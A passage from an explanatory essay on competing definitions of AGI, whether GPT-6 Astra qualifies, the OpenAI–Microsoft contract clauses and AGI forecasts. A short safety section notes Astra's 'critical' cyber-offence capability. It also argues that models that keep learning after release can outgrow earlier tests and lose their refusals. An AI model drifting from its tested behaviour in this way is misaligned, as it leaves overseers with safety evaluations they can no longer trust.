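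This is a plausible account of why people learn quickly. But Lake and colleagues are describing what "truly human-like" machines need, and a machine could reach human-level performance in some other way. Their account is therefore a good reason for engineers to try causal models, but not to include them in the definition of AGI.

### Is generality a separate property?

Some people think that one property explains all these abilities. Thane Ruthenis argued in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, "with nothing in-between". A system that has it can invent new concepts and keep building on them, limited only by its resources. If Ruthenis is right, the separate requirements describe the effects of generality.

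Ruthenis's main evidence is that people seem able to understand anything they study. Octopuses have some specialised abilities, but nobody has seen them succeed with plans that people can't make sense of. If minds were only collections of special-purpose tricks, Ruthenis would expect such plans to be common. This evidence is weak, because people might not notice a plan they couldn't understand, or might attribute its success to luck. Ruthenis also makes an exception for the limits of human working memory, which could cover much of what people can't understand.

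One of the commenters who objected to the post pointed out that logic, planning and strategic games all seemed to need a core of general intelligence until engineers built separate programs for them. The commenter also suggested that a threshold might exist but be very low. Some extremely simple machines can run any program given enough time and memory, and AI systems may have passed a similar threshold decades ago.

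Someone else thought it strange to give GPT-4 a zero for general intelligence, and suggested comparing progress to the sum

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r).

If each idea leads to r further useful ideas, the total number of ideas, starting from one, grows from 2 to 10 as r rises from 0.5 to 0.9. When r reaches 1, the total has no limit. The sum is only an analogy, but it shows how generality could be a matter of degree and still produce a sudden change.

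They also disagreed about whether behaviour could reveal the property. Ruthenis thought nobody could tell a weak AGI from a very capable system of another kind by watching what it did. A commenter asked how Ruthenis knew, in that case, that other people were generally intelligent. Ruthenis relied mainly on introspection and on a theoretical argument that human concepts can represent anything. The commenter thought people's success at science, which we can observe, was much better evidence.

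One test would be to train an AI on everything people knew up to some date and see whether it can make later discoveries. Ruthenis objected that if the discoveries came soon after that date, the AI might only be combining ideas from distant fields that no single person had studied. If the gap ran from 1940 to 2020, most people would fail too. A gap somewhere in between might work, but Ruthenis didn't know how to choose it. The commenter suggested removing a whole field, such as computational complexity theory, from the training data and then giving the AI the problems that had led people to develop it.

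The objection about combining ideas is hard to assess because human scientists also combine ideas they already know. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, but someone who shares Ruthenis's view could describe each solution as a new combination of old ideas. Unless its supporters say in advance which discoveries would count, the view can't help anyone decide whether a particular system is an AGI. Testers can still give a system problems from a field that its developers kept out of the training data, and see how many it solves.

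## Has AGI arrived, and what depends on the answer?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*.

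Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was less cautious, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*).

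Huang's financial interest is a reason to want better evidence than his word, but it doesn't make the claim false.

### What did they mean by AGI?

Neither man defined AGI in his announcement, though both had said something about its meaning elsewhere. In March Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was the ability to create a $1 billion company, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. This is an odd test of generality, because almost no human could pass it, while a program that only designed one hugely popular game might. An analyst told Roytburg that "it's a hypothetical" until one person with an AI model, or an AI agent alone, builds such a company.

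Brockman came closer to a definition in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the launch. The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning. Brockman replied that what matters is whether a system behaves like "something that can learn, that can learn from you", and adapts to its user's needs. He considered it a detail whether the system does this by changing its weights or by writing notes. His standard is close to the fast-learning proposal, but he judges learning only by behaviour and doesn't say how much learning is enough.

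He also predicted that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about what people will say, so it could come true even if they all had different thresholds in mind.

AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests of general intelligence proposed over the decades, and found the evidence patchy. Astra had excellent scores in mathematics, but nobody had tried it on some other tests. The comparison for the Turing test had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

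The comparison also carries a risk of crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model found the proof, and Astra turned it into a form a computer could check.

### The ten tasks

One of the tests in the comparison is a bet. In December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would manage eight by the end of 2027. The tasks, slightly shortened, are:

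1. Watch a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and characters without inventing anything.
2. Read new novels and answer similar questions about them.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
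7. Write fiction and non-fiction books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. The judges can accept some tailoring to each task, up to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but not ten completely separate systems. Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses, and Marcus gives $2,000 to one of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins. In an ordinary bet at those odds, Brundage would break even only if his chance of winning was

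20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%.

Marcus and Brundage say that ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, two need an expert, and four would be hard even for the most capable people alive. A system that could do everything an ordinary adult or an expert can do would therefore pass only six of the ten. Forrester objects that some of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. The objection is fair if failing is supposed to show that a system isn't an AGI, but the bet's only claim is that passing would be strong evidence that it is.

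According to a forum thread, *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote when Astra came out that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Some of them now look within reach. Leading models have nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, although its small turn-based games are much simpler than most video games. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to task 10, but the bet requires success on all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The proof might persuade the judges on task 9, even though there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

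So AI may pass two of the hardest tasks before anyone has checked whether it knows when to laugh at a film.

### The case that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived. According to Musser, they said so because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. He told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language", and he calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can go on to do much else.

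Musser objects that people who lose their language through brain damage can often still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so language is a separate faculty in humans. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly, and that they can use other programs where they are weak.

His definition requires breadth but almost no particular level of performance. By that standard, he is right that the 2023 models were AGI. DeepMind's researchers rated the same chatbots only "Emerging AGI". The two sides seem to agree about what the chatbots could do but disagree about whether "AGI" needs the qualifier "Emerging".

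In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in Nature that current models have human-level general intelligence. They compared a model with an individual person and argued that, since nobody is good at everything, an AI doesn't have to be either.

Comparing AI with an individual person is a sensible correction to definitions that no human could meet. But a person's weaknesses are usually familiar ones, such as not speaking Mandarin or being bad at algebra. GPT-5's inability to store new long-term memories was a different kind of weakness. Whether today's models compare favourably with an individual therefore depends on how far notes and saved files have made up for it.

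### The case that it is not

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how much data current models are trained on. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should be more compact than a person and learn better from far less text, without needing the whole internet. His objection is much weaker for anyone who excludes pretraining and counts only what the finished model needs to learn a new task.

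Ben Goertzel uses Astra and finds that it does only things he could do himself, but faster. If anything, this supports the claim that Astra is a human-level AGI. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark, which matters if AGI has to be inventive, as it does for those who define it as an artificial scientist.

Some of Astra's results in mathematics count against Goertzel. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra helped lower it to 186. Goertzel could reply that improving a known bound is less creative than thinking of a new question, but he would then need to say what kind of result would change his mind.

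Marcus relies on two standards, his list with Brundage and a test battery he helped Hendrycks and colleagues develop. The battery requires the abilities of a well-educated adult. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that by that standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had asked GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

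One anecdote about an older model proves little, but results on longer tasks suggest the same thing. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. The AutomationBench score was more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1%, so progress is fast. But OpenAI compares Astra only with other models on these tests, so we can't tell from the 41.4% whether a competent office worker would do better.

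Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 does not settle the question either. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that the test measures only one part of general intelligence, and that the word "general" probably means "there will never be a single test".

### One system, many verdicts

The table gives the verdict that each definition supports for the best systems of late 2026.

| Definition | Test | Latest evidence | Verdict |
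|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended breadth (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Does many tasks it had no direct training for | Language models could do this in 2023 | AGI since 2023 |
| Most valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Outperforms people at most jobs | Astra: 41.4% on AutomationBench, with no test across most jobs | Not tested |
| Median skilled adult (DeepMind's "Competent" level) | Matches skilled adults at most mental tasks | The chatbots of 2023 fell short | Not AGI in 2023; no newer rating |
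| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 100% across ten abilities | GPT-5: 57% in 2025 | Not AGI in 2025; newer models not tested |
| Ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | At least eight, according to a panel of judges | Marcus knew of no passes in September | Undecided until the end of 2027 |
| A $1 billion company (Huang) | An AI creates one | No known example | Not shown |
| Any kind of input | Handles text, images and sound; for some people, also controls a body | GPT-5: 4 out of 10 for vision and 6 for hearing in 2025 | Partly met; a body not tested |
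| Causal model | Finds causes by experiment and acts on them | Astra: perfect in one set of small systems, 43% on harder repairs | Partly met |
| Fast learning from existing knowledge | Learns unfamiliar games in few moves | GPT-6.2 Astra: 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its memory preserved | Met for short games; lasting learning not tested |
| Fast learning from scratch (Bach) | Needs less data than people do, counting all training | Pretraining uses vastly more text than a child meets | Not AGI |

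AGI has clearly arrived only under the least demanding definition, but the table doesn't support a confident "no" for most of the others. The definitions that compare AI with working adults are probably closest to what most people mean by AGI, and the main problem with applying them is that nobody has run the tests on current models. Testers could score GPT-6.2 Astra on the 2025 battery with the existing instructions, which would be more informative than another announcement.

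### A contract that used to depend on AGI

For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the terms from then on. The companies needed a more exact definition than the one in OpenAI's charter, and reportedly settled on systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit, the most that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to.

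OpenAI (2025) announced new terms that October. If the company declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. Two things depended on the panel's decision:

- OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on the decision. They would last through 2032, even for models built after AGI.

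These terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. They also made the panel's job awkward, because using the profit definition would have meant judging a business forecast.

The current terms between OpenAI and Microsoft date from 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but no longer exclusively. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. Brockman confirmed this at Astra's launch in September 2026, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). A year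 earlier, the same remark could have started a dispute worth billions of dollars.

Another contract may still depend on AGI. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) reported in February that Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock-market listing. According to GeekWire, the final filings require Amazon to buy its remaining shares within five business days of a certain milestone. But the companies redacted the milestone's definition, so outsiders can't tell whether it mentions AGI.

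### Forecasts that move with the definition

A forecast of when AGI will arrive means little without a definition of AGI. Agüera y Arcas thinks it has already arrived. Brundage expected strong evidence by the end of 2027. Aguilera Briones cites an older survey in which experts gave even odds that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. They gave the same odds for the full automation of labour by 2116.

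Those two survey questions are nearly the same. Machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, since jobs are made of tasks. The 69-year gap between the answers therefore suggests that the wording influenced them at least as much as the experts' beliefs about technology did. AI has advanced much faster since the survey than most forecasters expected, so both dates are probably too late.

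Halperin proposes looking instead at financial markets, particularly real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation). People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, so rates have to be higher to persuade them to save. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about one point to real rates. If investors believed the AI executives who talk of 10% growth, real rates would be near 10%.

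Share prices are harder to read, even Nvidia's. A profit of $100 that arrives in ten years is worth

100 / 1.02^10 ≈ $82

today at an interest rate of 2%, but only

100 / 1.10^10 ≈ $39

at 10%. Good news about AI could therefore raise Nvidia's expected profits and still lower its share price.

Real interest rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of this to spending on data centres, but Astra hardly moved them. Roytburg reports that the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term government bond yields fell slightly, on average, around major model releases, which suggests the models disappointed investors.

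This is useful evidence about what investors expect, but weak evidence about whether a system is an AGI. A survey Halperin helped run found that most people expect AI to add about half a percentage point to growth. By his rule, that would raise real rates by only half a point, which is easy to miss among everything else that affects them. The test could detect explosive economic growth, but it would probably miss a machine that matched most office workers if companies took ten years to adopt it.

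### Safety when a system keeps learning

OpenAI's safety rules for Astra didn't depend on whether it was an AGI. The company slowed the release because Astra might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, which it had reached by the day it came out. According to Axios, this means Astra can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

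Learning after release creates a different problem, because a system's test results can become outdated even if no one releases a new model. Suppose testers find in March that an office assistant can't write a working computer virus. If its skills are fixed, that result should still mostly hold in September, although users may have found cleverer prompts or given it new tools. But if the assistant keeps learning from its work at a security company, the result could be wrong by May.

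Testers would then have to examine systems already in use. Each customer's copy might have learned different things, so finding one copy safe would be little evidence that another is. If a system stores what it learns in a file of notes, people can delete a dangerous entry. It is much harder to see what a model has learned through changes to its weights, and further training could make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

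Astra already does some of this in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, where it can keep notes when its context fills up and search its earlier work. Keeping and searching notes is much less than months of learning on the job, but it shows why a definition that ignores learning could mislead someone planning for safety.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI surpasses people, with safeguards in place before each step up. This approach works best if capability rises in steps, with each new model. A system that improved a little every day would need a different rule, such as a new test at fixed intervals or whenever it started a new kind of work.

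### Should people stop using the term?

If contracts and safety rules can be written without the word "AGI", perhaps the term isn't needed elsewhere either. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that it is so vague that it mostly benefits people who use it to raise money. They object that promises of AGI helped to justify Stargate, a huge data-centre project, and a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the United States. They also say that such promises distract from present problems, as when politicians suggest that AI will solve homelessness.

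Part of their argument is out of date. They describe chatbots as good at one thing, predicting words, and doubt that such programs could do science by themselves, but AI systems have since solved major open problems in mathematics. The political objection doesn't depend on AI being weak, though. A government that delays building homes because it expects AGI is making a mistake if AI turns out not to build any, even if AI can prove new theorems.

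Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more concerned with science. Their 2025 paper asks researchers to stop treating AGI as their "north-star goal" and to set more specific goals instead. They think the word makes researchers seem to agree on what they are trying to build when they don't. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the same year that AGI "is not a milestone", because reaching it would not suddenly change the economy or the risks of AI. Astra's launch fits their view fairly well, since OpenAI had to act because of Astra's cybersecurity skills, while the announcement of an AGI era changed almost nothing.

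Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, answers the complaint about vagueness by arguing that a target can look vague simply because it is now close. A city is a clear enough destination from 200 kilometres away, but it is hard to say where it begins once a traveller reaches the suburbs. The best systems of 2010 were so far from AGI that they would have failed every definition in the table, so the differences between the definitions rarely mattered then.

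Irving's point explains why the term "AGI" was good enough to name a distant goal but has become so hard to apply. It justifies the term's past use better than its future use, because we need a more precise definition as we get closer to the goal.
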